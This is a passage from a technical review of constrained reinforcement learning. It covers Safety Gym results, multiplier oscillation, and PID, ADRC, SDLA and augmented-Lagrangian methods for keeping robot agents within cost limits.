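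Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a plane, Car has two driven wheels and Doggo walks on four legs. Each must reach goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target, while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter give 18 environments.

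Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. The cost limit was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. Batches were 30,000 steps for Point and Car and 60,000 for Doggo, which gives about 330 and 1,700 iterations.

The table gives final scores relative to unconstrained PPO. A violation of 0 means cost was within the limit, and a violation of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The cost rate counts unsafe steps over all of training.

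| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Point only | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.01 | 0.55 |

CPO's excess cost was 59% of PPO's, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. This contradicted the original CPO results, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in CPO's updates on these harder tasks. Ray's colleagues included Achiam, who had led the CPO paper, so the finding did not come from a rival group. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel later summarised the finding as simple Lagrangian algorithms doing as well as CPO or better.

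That ranking depends on the rule that any agent over the limit is worse than any agent within it. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method. The rule suits a safety requirement, but the Lagrangian scores are less impressive than they look. On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents met the limit but learned almost nothing of the task, even though unconstrained PPO could make the same robot walk.

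Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that the results do not show the best performance any of them can achieve. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments. OpenAI, their employer, called the results preliminary in its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019). SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai* lists an experimental SAC-Lagrangian in the accompanying code, but the published tables cover only PPO, TRPO and CPO.

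### What an average cost near the limit can hide

PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 is an average over 54 runs. That average is consistent with every run going slightly over the limit, or with 53 runs satisfying it and one exceeding it by 1.4 times as much as unconstrained PPO did. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who intends to deploy a single trained policy.

Averaging has the same effect within a single policy. A robot that is unsafe for 250 steps in one episode out of ten and safe in the other nine has an average cost of 25, which meets the limit. Training longer will not fix this. Keeping every episode below the limit requires a different constraint.

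Final scores also leave out the costs incurred during training, which matter when a real robot does the learning. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If the average training episode meets the limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, the cost rate is at most 0.025, which still allows 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million.

A run with violent oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a bad start can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run. In the two-action problem, for example, the cost rate would look nearly perfect after a long run even though the policy never stops oscillating. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a new metric for safety during training, for use alongside learning curves and the cost rate.

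### Later benchmarks

Safety Gym is no longer maintained. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) took over its tasks and added new robots and kinds of task, including some that limit a robot's speed. It also compared several implementations of the same algorithms by dividing average reward by average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.51 in SafePO, the same group's library, and 0.40 in OpenAI's original code. CPO scored 0.56 in SafePO, 0.27 in OpenAI's code and 0.17 in a third library.

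CPO therefore scores higher than TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but lower in OpenAI's code. The ratio of reward to cost is a crude score because it does not show whether an agent met the limit. But CPO's score differs threefold between the libraries, far more than the algorithms' scores differ within SafePO, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.64. The 2019 finding may therefore reflect one implementation of CPO as much as the algorithm itself. A later section covers a study of 2,480 runs that measured the effect of step sizes and other settings.

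Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tried to remove this problem by giving every method the same TRPO base, the same small networks and the same training procedure, so that the methods differ only in how they handle safety. They sort the constrained methods into three groups:

- CPO and a variant that first improves reward and then projects the policy back inside the limit.
- Lagrangian-based methods, which include TRPO-Lagrangian, a version with a multiplier for each state, and a method that adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective.
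- Hierarchical methods, which correct each action after the policy has chosen it.

The second group is a loose one because it includes the barrier method, which has no learned multiplier and whose penalty grows without limit as cost approaches the threshold from below. The barrier method's results are therefore weak evidence about primal-dual methods, so it is better to compare individual algorithms than groups. Zhao and colleagues note that TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint, whereas CPO has a worst-case bound on its violation. In earlier experiments by Ray and colleagues, however, TRPO-Lagrangian met the constraint better than CPO did.

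OmniSafe adds a Lagrange multiplier λ to six algorithms, including PPO, TRPO and SAC. Its documentation overstates the Lagrangian method's effect in claiming that it turns an unsafe algorithm into a safe one. The same page lists the method's problems, including overshoot, settings that need changing for each task, and difficulty with several costs at once. According to the page, a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

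By 2025, some researchers wanted much stricter cost limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests the SafePO versions of PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO and others on the more cluttered Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero. It reports both the probability that a policy is safe and its average cost, and flags any method whose safety probability is below 50%. A policy can't meet a zero limit by offsetting high-cost episodes with low-cost ones, because costs are never negative and the average can be zero only if almost every episode has zero cost.

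A zero limit is also the hardest setting for the multiplier. The update becomes

λ ← λ + η_λ J_C

and since J_C cannot be negative, λ can never fall. Every accident during early exploration raises the penalty permanently. Slater's condition fails as well, because no policy has a cost strictly below zero, so nothing guarantees that a finite λ* exists. Poor results from Lagrangian baselines at this limit are thus partly a consequence of the update rule, and they do not show how the same algorithms behave at a limit of 25.

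### World-model agents

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) report in *SafeDreamer* that when the cost limit is close to zero, earlier Lagrangian methods either exceed it or fail at the task. They attribute this to errors in the critics. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts future states, rewards and costs, and can use it to test actions before taking them.

In one version, the agent plans at every step. It samples many action sequences and predicts the cost of each. If too few have a predicted cost below the limit, it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. Otherwise, it keeps only the sequences below the limit and ranks them by J_R − λJ_C. A PID update adjusts the multiplier λ using the cost of real episodes. Planning at every step is slow, so a second version instead trains a policy on imagined 15-step sequences with an augmented Lagrangian.

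Huang and colleagues claim nearly zero cost on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent sees only camera images. This is a considerable improvement on the 2019 baselines, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the multiplier, because the agent in the planning version discards sequences it predicts to be unsafe before λ affects the ranking.

Latyshev and colleagues argue that a fixed limit creates a conflict for such agents, because it has to be loose enough for exploration and tight enough to make the final policy safe. Their agent replaces the planner's fixed limit with the average predicted cost of its current policy's action sequences, so the threshold changes as the policy learns. It carries out a planned action only when its critics rate that action at least as good as the policy's choice on both reward and cost. Otherwise it follows the policy, which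 it trains with an augmented Lagrangian and a strict cost limit of 0.1. They report near-zero violations across several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, though these are again the developers' own results.

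## PID control of the multiplier

In the two-action problem, the cost and multiplier oscillate around the solution because λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Control engineers usually correct this fault with a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues applied this method to the Lagrange multiplier.

### The standard update as integral control

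Stooke and colleagues describe constrained training as a feedback loop. The policy update turns the current parameters and λ into new parameters, the batch of experience provides a measurement of J_C, and a control rule calculates the next λ from the measured costs and the limit d. In the standard method, λ is a running total of violations as long as it stays above zero, which makes the rule an integral controller. A quarter-cycle lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

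The controller still needs the running total, because when the limit binds, λ has to stay at a positive value λ* while the violation is zero. A rule that set λ to K_P times the current violation would need a permanent violation of λ*/K_P to hold λ at λ*. In the two-action problem, a gain of K_P = 4 would let the cost settle at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep the integral term and add two faster ones.

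### The algorithm

The PID update has three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The running total I and the previous cost J_prev both start at zero. Each training iteration then goes as follows:

1. Estimate J_C from the new batch and compute the violation Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last iteration, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
3. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
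4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store J_C as J_prev and train the policy with the new λ.

Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the standard update with η_λ = K_I. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the present violation, the integral term K_I I to past violations, and the derivative term K_D ∂ responds to a rising cost, even if it is still below the limit.

Suppose d = 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.05 and I = 0, and the cost jumps from 20 to 40. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.75, 0.15 and 1.00, so λ = 1.90, whereas the integral term alone would give 0.15. If the next batch has a cost of 30, the terms are 0.25, 0.20 and 0, so λ drops to 0.45 while the cost is still over the limit, because the cost is already falling.

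The projection on I keeps the running total from going negative during a long safe period, which would delay the response to a later violation. The projection on ∂ makes the derivative term resist increases in cost but not decreases. The projection on λ has the same purpose as in the basic loop. When the cost is below the limit, K_P Δ is negative, so λ can fall well before the running total does.

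This λ can change a lot from one iteration to the next, so Stooke and colleagues use two critics and the division by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

### Where the damping comes from

The oscillator of Platt and Barr shows why the proportional term works. As before, x descends f + λg, and the constraint is g = 0. With a proportional and an integral term, λ = K_P g + K_I ∫g dt, so

λ̇ = K_I g + K_P ġ, where ġ = ∇gᵀẋ

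Differentiating ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g with respect to time gives

ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g

Substituting λ̇ and writing A for ∇²f + λ∇²g, as before, gives

ẍ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + K_I g∇g = 0

The only change from the original equation is the extra friction matrix K_P ∇g∇gᵀ, which Stooke and colleagues write as β∇g∇gᵀ. For any velocity ẋ, ẋᵀ(∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ = (∇gᵀẋ)² = ġ² ≥ 0, so the proportional term removes energy at a rate of K_P ġ² whenever the cost is changing. A quadratic penalty on violation, covered in the next section, adds the same matrix.

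In a CMDP written in visit frequencies, A is zero, so this is the only friction. Multiplying the equation by ∇gᵀ leaves an equation for the violation alone:

g̈ + K_P|∇g|² ġ + K_I|∇g|² g = 0

This is a spring with friction. It stops oscillating once K_P reaches 2√K_I/|∇g|, so a larger integral gain needs a larger proportional gain.

The derivative term has a different effect. Without the projection, it adds K_D g̈ to λ̇, and the equation becomes

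(1 + K_D|∇g|²) g̈ + K_P|∇g|² ġ + K_I|∇g|² g = 0

The extra factor on g̈ acts as added mass, so the cost accelerates more slowly and overshoots less. But added mass does not remove energy, so in this linear case the oscillation would never die out if the derivative term were used without a proportional one. When the constraint is curved, the derivative term also adds a force that depends on the curvature along the direction of motion. Stooke and colleagues call the derivative term's effect predictive but warn that it may cause instability.

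The derivation assumes exact gradients, continuous time and an equality constraint. Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand in their experiments and left a rigorous analysis of the gains to future work.

### The two-action problem with a proportional term

In the two-action problem, let λ = μ + K_P(p − 0.5), where μ is the integral part and grows at the rate η_λ(p − 0.5). With the same approximations near the solution as before, the motion follows

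θ̈ + (η_p K_P/16) θ̇ + (η_p η_λ/16) θ = 0

The oscillation disappears when the friction coefficient equals twice the square root of the spring coefficient, which gives

K_P = 8√(η_λ/η_p)

At η_p = 1 and η_λ = 0.04, this critical gain is 1.6. The table shows how smaller and larger gains behave near the solution at the same step sizes.

| K_P | Size of oscillation after one full cycle | Updates for a deviation to shrink to about a third |
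|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never |
| 0.25 | 37% | 128 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 32 |
| 1.6 | no oscillation | about 20 |
| 16 | no oscillation | about 400 |

Even a gain far below the critical value makes the oscillation die out. Too large a gain slows the return to the limit, because the proportional term holds the cost just above the limit, where a small violation keeps λ near 1 and the integral term grows slowly. Discrete updates also cap the gain at about 32, above which each policy step would overshoot the solution by more than it corrects.

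The proportional term reduces the first overshoot less than the later ones. Starting from θ = 0 and λ = 0 with K_P = 1.6, the cost peaks at 0.88 after about 32 updates, compared with 0.96 after 61 updates without the term. At a cost of 0.88, the term contributes only 0.6 to λ, so μ must reach 0.4 before λ reaches 1 and the cost can start to fall. The cost then returns to within 0.01 of the limit by about update 120 and stays there, whereas the standard update would repeat the overshoot every 244 updates.

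If training settles at λ*, the violations summed over training are at least λ*/K_I, or 25 units here, whatever the values of K_P and K_D. The proportional and derivative terms are zero at λ*, so the running total must have reached λ*/K_I, and each iteration adds at most its own violation to that total. With K_P = 16, the excess cost never rises above 0.0625, but it takes about 400 updates to fade and still adds up to 25. Only a larger K_I, or a running total that starts above zero, lowers this minimum.

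### Experiments on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the PID update to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with limits of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. Their policy network includes a recurrent layer. Each batch holds 128 steps from each of 104 parallel environments, and they updated λ once per batch, using undiscounted episode cost as the controller's input.

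The cost of a batch is noisy, so the controller smooths it. The proportional term uses a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each iteration, so it responds to roughly the last 20 iterations. The "present" violation is therefore an average over about a quarter of a million steps. The derivative term compares smoothed costs 15 iterations apart.

On DoggoButton1, they first compared the standard update at K_I = 10⁻² with the same update plus a proportional term (K_P = 1), at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The standard update oscillated at these limits, and the proportional term damped the oscillations in both cost and reward.

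They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, mainly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. To score each run they added up the violations over all training iterations:

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Safe iterations cannot cancel unsafe ones in this sum, as they can in a cost rate, so it penalises oscillation. It still averages over the episodes within a batch. On all four tasks, adding a proportional term lowered the sum for K_I below 10⁻¹, and above that value the integral term dominated. On DoggoGoal2, most oscillations fell to noise level for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high up to 10⁻¹. In averages over four runs per K_I, the proportional term gave combinations of high final return and low summed violation that the standard update did not reach at any K_I.

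Stooke and colleagues tracked the cost weight u = λ/(1 + λ) over the first 500 iterations on DoggoButton1 to find out why the standard update loses return when K_I is large. With the standard update at K_I = 10⁻¹, the weight swung between its extremes, and many policy updates were based almost entirely on reward or almost entirely on cost. With K_I = 10⁻³ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady despite the noise, and the policy could learn the task at every iteration. Cost control was good in both cases, but long-run return was higher with the proportional term.

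The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1, with or without a proportional term, and slowed the cost's approach to its limit. In another test, the limit rose during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With a derivative term, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. This could be useful when people need time to step in before a system reaches its limit, and the standard update has no similar feature.

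Stooke and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on the Safety Gym benchmark. Their comparison with their own standard-update baseline is more informative, because both versions use the same network, batch size and PPO implementation.

### Other groups' comparisons

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw much less benefit from the PID update in *Sauté RL*, where they used it as an advanced baseline for their own method, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. After what they describe as significant tuning, they found no significant difference between the PID update and TRPO-Lagrangian. The table gives their training results for the Car robot, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 for the PID version.

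| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 2.96 ± 0.46 | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.47 | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.61 | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |

At the same task score, the PID version had a lower mean cost but a worse extreme tail. The task may explain the lack of a clear difference. Sootla and colleagues set the limit at the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the limit hardly binds, λ* is close to zero and there is little oscillation to damp. On Reacher, a robot-arm task with a limit of 10 and an unconstrained mean cost of 18.15, the 99th percentile of cost was 10.94 for the PID version and 14.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that the PID update made training somewhat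 more stable. Their result is good evidence that damping cannot fix a limit that applies only to the average, but weak evidence that the PID update fails to reduce oscillation.

A larger set of comparisons favours the PID update. Yu and colleagues report baseline results from the archive of HASARD, a suite of six tasks at three levels of difficulty in which the agent sees only first-person images. PPO with the PID update earned a higher mean reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings and a lower mean cost in 16. It met the cost limit in nine settings and exceeded it by at most 5% in the others, whereas PPO-Lagrangian met it in three. These averages come from three runs per baseline and do not measure oscillation directly, but neither group was trying to promote these baselines.

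### Integral build-up under tight limits

Besides lagging, a running total can suffer from what control engineers call integral windup. If the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe, large violations accumulate in I before the policy has learned to avoid them. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost stays at 100 for the first 50 iterations. I then reaches 3,750, which adds 37.5 to λ at K_I = 0.01, so reward has a weight of under 3% in the policy gradient. If the policy then keeps its cost 5 below the limit, I takes 750 iterations to return to zero. A proportional term helps little, because at K_P = 0.05 it subtracts only 0.25 from λ during that time.

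Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, met this problem when they added a PID update to their own agent and found that oscillation persisted. They replace the running total with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1

At w = 0.05, the integral term I could never exceed 75 in the example, and it would lose half its value about 14 iterations after the violations stopped.

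With this fix, the integral term can no longer hold λ at λ* while the cost is at its limit. At a steady state I equals Δ, so λ = (K_P + K_I)Δ, and the cost must stay above its limit by λ*/(K_P + K_I) to hold λ at λ*. The weighted average is therefore a smoothed proportional term. The printed algorithm also differs from the equation, because it replaces Δ − I with max(0, Δ − I), so I can rise but never fall. The paper reports fewer violations than CPO and several Lagrangian baselines on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 at a limit of 25. But its agent also has new critics and a rule that picks the lowest-cost action from several samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted average.

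### ADRC-Lagrangian

A PID rule reacts to the cost without a model of what is driving it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a separate group, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the forces acting on a system and cancels them. They model the cost as

J̈_C = f − λ

where f, the disturbance, stands for everything except the penalty that changes the course of the cost, including reward learning and sampling noise. The paper prints +λ, but a higher penalty has to slow the cost down, and its final update rule follows only with the minus sign.

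An observer keeps an estimate f̂, which moves towards f at a speed set by a gain ω_o. The multiplier then cancels f̂ and steers the cost along a reference curve r(t) with its own proportional and derivative gains, k_ap and k_ad:

λ = k_ap(J_C − r) + k_ad(J̇_C − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈

The reference curve starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit:

r̈ = −2c_r ṙ − c_r²(r − d)

If the cost starts at 100 with zero slope, the limit is 25 and c_r = 0.1, the curve falls to about 55 after 20 time units and 28 after 50. The controller counts only cost above this curve as error, so early violations don't accumulate in its integral term. The drawback is that the agent is explicitly allowed to exceed the limit at the start.

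Solving for f̂ gives a much more familiar rule. With e = J_C − r,

λ = (k_ap + ω_o k_ad) e + (k_ad + ω_o) ė + ω_o k_ap ∫e dt − r̈

The method of Zhang and colleagues is a PID rule that tracks a moving target. They correctly present PID as a special case, but this also means that when r is fixed at d, the observer only selects the PID gains. The practical novelty is the reference curve and how they set ω_o.

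For stability, ω_o has to exceed a bound that depends on how sharply f can respond to the cost and its rate of change. These sensitivities aren't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from ratios of successive differences in measured cost and keeps the largest ratio. This seems fragile with noisy batches, since a ratio becomes very large when two successive costs are nearly equal. The paper also proves that the observer's error is smaller than an integral controller's at every frequency, and that its lag is smaller if ω_o is large enough. Neither result compares the method with PID control.

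The abstract claims reductions of up to 74% in safety violations, 89% in their magnitude and 67% in average cost. All three figures match a single row of a sensitivity test, in which PPO with k_ap = 0.01 on a racing-car task, RacecarGoal, is compared with the PID baseline. The share of training spent over the limit fell there from 79.25% to 20.43%, the mean violation from 23.88 to 2.50, and the average cost from 46.44 to 15.42. The main comparison covers four algorithms on two tasks and shows smaller gains. Its violation rates, in percent, were:

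| Base algorithm | Task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

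DDPG and TD3, like SAC, learn from stored experience. ADRC consistently lowered the violation rate relative to PID, by 3% to 42%. On RacecarGoal, however, the improvement almost disappeared for DDPG and TD3, and the PPO results varied between seeds by more than 20 percentage points. The PID update beat the standard one in seven of the eight rows.

In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 79% for the PID baseline, 65% for ADRC without the reference curve, 54% for ADRC without the adaptive ω_o, and 33% for ADRC with both. Without the reference curve, ADRC has the form of a PID rule, so the drop from 79% to 65% must come from better gains, and careful tuning of the baseline might have achieved some of it. On a simulated swimming robot, ADRC's final policies exceeded the limit about half as often as PID's with PPO and about a third as often with TRPO.

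### Structural Dual Adaptation

PID and ADRC both use past costs to set λ. Yu and colleagues' Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) instead computes λ from scratch for each batch by solving a small optimisation problem. SDLA is meant to replace the bang-bang response of λ to a frozen policy with a smooth one.

Let R and C be the discounted reward and cost of an episode, E the average over episodes of the current policy and c the average of C. SDLA chooses the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises

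g(λ) = τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

Here τ and β are positive settings. The logarithm is a soft version of a maximum over episodes, so the episodes with the highest penalised return R − λC count most. The quadratic term keeps λ from growing too fast. The slope and curvature of g are

g′(λ) = d − c − m(λ) + λ/β

g″(λ) = Var(C)/τ + 1/β

where m(λ) is the average cost when each episode has the weight exp((R − λC)/τ), and the variance uses the same weights. The curvature is always at least 1/β, so g is strongly convex and has exactly one minimum, which changes continuously with the batch. To find it, the algorithm repeatedly compares g at two points inside the interval and discards the third that cannot contain the minimum. Fifteen rounds narrow an interval of length 10 to about 0.02, with no step size to tune.

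The penalty switches on when g′(0) is negative, that is, when

c + m(0) > d

This can happen while the average cost is still below the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, m(0) equals c and the penalty starts at half the limit. Up to the cap, the solution is then

λ = β(2c − d)

This is a proportional controller with gain 2β and a target of d/2. It keeps no running total, so it avoids quarter-cycle lag and windup, but nothing makes it settle at the limit.

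In the two-action problem, the policy stops changing only at λ = 1, where both actions have the same penalised return and m equals p. Setting the slope g′ to zero there gives p = 0.25 + 1/(2β). With β = 2, the cost settles at the limit of 0.5. With β = 4, it settles at 0.375 and leaves part of the allowance unused, and with β = 1 it settles at 0.75 and breaks the limit. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that the equilibrium is optimal if β equals λ* divided by the weighted cost at the optimum, but this value is unknown before training.

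For other values of β, they give bounds that apply to small problems with exact tables and an entropy bonus. If some policy keeps its cost σ below the limit and the cap on λ is high enough, the equilibrium violation is at most G/(βσ), where G is an upper bound on how much more any other policy could score than that one. The loss of reward is at most βC_max²/4, where C_max is the largest possible discounted cost. Raising β therefore tightens the first bound and loosens the second. Their convergence theorem also requires the product of the policy's sensitivity to λ and λ's sensitivity to the policy to be below 1, which favours a small β.

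On the five speed-limited robots of OmniSafe's velocity benchmark, with a limit of 25, PPO-SDLA met the limit every time. It had the highest reward among the PPO-based methods that did so on four robots, though by about 2% or less on three of them. On the fifth, Ant, PPO-Lagrangian earned marginally more. The difference during training was larger:

| Robot | Method | Iterations over the limit | Mean overshoot | Mean change in λ per update |
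|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.008 |
| Ant | PPO-SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.087 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.012 |
| Walker2d | PPO-SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.115 |

SDLA's multiplier moves about ten times as much per update, as expected of a proportional controller. The OmniSafe experiments don't include a PID baseline, which would have been the natural comparison.

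Part of the gain comes from starting the penalty early. On Ant, a version with the centre of the surrogate fixed at d exceeded the limit in 52.9% of updates. Fixing the centre at d/2, with β doubled to match SDLA's threshold, reduced this to 24.8%. SDLA's centre, which adjusts with the average cost, reduced it further to 6.7%.

HASARD includes a PID baseline. PPO-SDLA was the only method there whose mean cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. It also earned more reward than a human player in six settings, although the human average covers only ten episodes per setting.

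Some of this gain probably doesn't come from the multiplier. On the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, PPO-SDLA earned a reward of 19.46, the PID version 8.99 and unconstrained PPO 9.68. A cost limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must have been stuck at a poor policy, and the archived baselines may have had less suitable settings. The mean cost in that setting was 12.80 against a limit of 50, which fits a controller that targets a cost well below the limit.

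## Augmented Lagrangians and penalty terms

A PID update damps the oscillation by changing the rule for λ. The quadratic penalty that Platt and Barr used changes the policy's objective, not the rule for λ, and gives an augmented Lagrangian. The version for inequality limits such as J_C ≤ d is named after Powell, Hestenes and Rockafellar, who published it between 1969 and 1973.

### Eliminating the slack variable

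Let g = J_C − d be the violation, which is negative when the policy stays below the limit. Simply adding a penalty on g² would punish a policy for being safer than necessary. A slack variable z ≥ 0 avoids this by absorbing the unused allowance, so that g ≤ 0 becomes the equation g + z = 0. The augmented Lagrangian of that equation is

J_R − λ(g + z) − (c/2)(g + z)²

where c > 0 is a constant called the penalty weight (the per-step cost is still written c(s, a)). For a fixed policy this is a parabola in z with its peak at g + z = −λ/c. If g is below −λ/c, a positive z reaches the peak, and the last two terms add up to λ²/(2c). If g is above −λ/c, the best allowed value is z = 0, and the terms are −λg − (c/2)g². One formula covers both cases:

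L_c(π, λ) = J_R − [max(0, λ + cg)² − λ²] / (2c)

The slack variable has disappeared, so the algorithm never has to train it. The policy gradient is

∇J_R − λ̃∇J_C, with λ̃ = max(0, λ + cg)

An existing Lagrangian algorithm therefore only needs to replace λ with λ̃ in its policy update. Suppose the cost limit is d = 25, with λ = 1 and c = 0.1. The weight on cost is then 2.5 at a cost of 40, 1 at the limit, 0.5 at a cost of 20, and zero at 15 or below. It rises linearly from zero at d − λ/c, well below the limit. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would have zero gradient at the limit, where the reward gradient still pushes the cost up.

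Gradient descent on L_c also changes the multiplier update:

λ ← λ + η_λ max(g, −λ/c)

This is the usual update unless the cost is far below the limit, in which case λ loses only a fraction η_λ/c of its value. One very safe batch therefore cannot reduce λ to zero. With the numbers above, η_λ = 0.05 and a cost of 5, the usual update would take λ from 1 to 0, while this one takes it to 0.5.

### Why a finite penalty weight is enough

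A quadratic penalty alone always leaves some violation. In the two-action problem it gives p = 0.5 + 1/c for c ≥ 2, so halving the violation requires doubling c.

The multiplier removes this violation at any positive c. L_c never exceeds the ordinary Lagrangian L, and for λ > 0 the two are equal only where g = 0. When the limit binds, the optimal constrained policy π* has g = 0, and it maximises L at λ* because the duality gap is zero. So no policy scores higher than π* under L_c at λ*, and any policy that scores equally well must also have g = 0 and earn the same reward. The maximisers of L_c at λ* are therefore exactly the optimal policies of the constrained problem.

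The penalty term removes the tie described earlier. In the two-action problem at λ = 1, L is 0.5 for every p, whereas L_c is 0.5 − (c/2)(p − 0.5)² near the limit and has a single peak at p = 0.5. Near λ = 1, the dual function also changes from a corner to the parabola 0.5 + (1 − λ)²/(2c). If the policy fully maximises L_c before each multiplier update and c = η_λ = 1, λ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 in two updates, and the policy then moves to p = 0.5 and stays there.

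This argument relies on the zero duality gap over all policies. For neural networks, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the ordinary Lagrangian can curve downward at a constrained solution, so gradient steps move away from it even when λ is correct. In the earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, the Lagrangian has curvature −1.15 at the solution, and the quadratic penalty adds 0.75c. The solution becomes a local minimum once c exceeds 1.54, but it is the lowest point on the whole interval only when c exceeds 4.6.

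A very large c makes the problem ill-conditioned. The penalty adds c∇g∇gᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives, which increases the curvature by c|∇g|² across the limit but not along it. If |∇g| = 1 and c = 100, the policy step size must stay below 0.02, or the cost will oscillate across the limit with growing amplitude. At that step size, if the curvature along the limit is 1, an error in that direction takes about 50 updates to shrink to a third.

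The weight c also multiplies sampling noise. If the average cost of a batch has a standard error of 5, the error in λ̃ is 0.5 at c = 0.1 and 50 at c = 10.

### The same dynamics as a proportional gain

For an equality constraint in continuous time, a quadratic penalty has exactly the same effect on the policy as a proportional term in the multiplier. Let x be the policy parameters, f = −J_R, and μ the multiplier of the augmented Lagrangian. Then

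ẋ = −∇f − (μ + cg)∇g, with μ̇ = η_λ g

Without its derivative term, the controller from the previous section uses λ = K_I∫g dt + K_P g where the augmented Lagrangian uses μ + cg. If K_I = η_λ, K_P = c, and both methods start from the same point, the integral term equals μ and the two equations for ẋ are identical. The gains in the earlier table for the two-action problem are therefore also penalty weights.

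The second-order equations seem to disagree. Differentiating ẋ for the augmented Lagrangian gives

ẍ + (∇²f + μ∇²g + cg∇²g + c∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + η_λ g∇g = 0

The equation for the proportional controller has no separate term cg∇²g because the λ in its matrix A = ∇²f + λ∇²g already includes the proportional part K_P g. Substituting λ = μ + cg turns one equation into the other.

### Discrete steps and inequality limits

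Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a discrete version. They write the controller as dual optimistic ascent, which corrects each multiplier step by the latest change in violation:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η_λ g_t + ω(g_t − g_{t−1})

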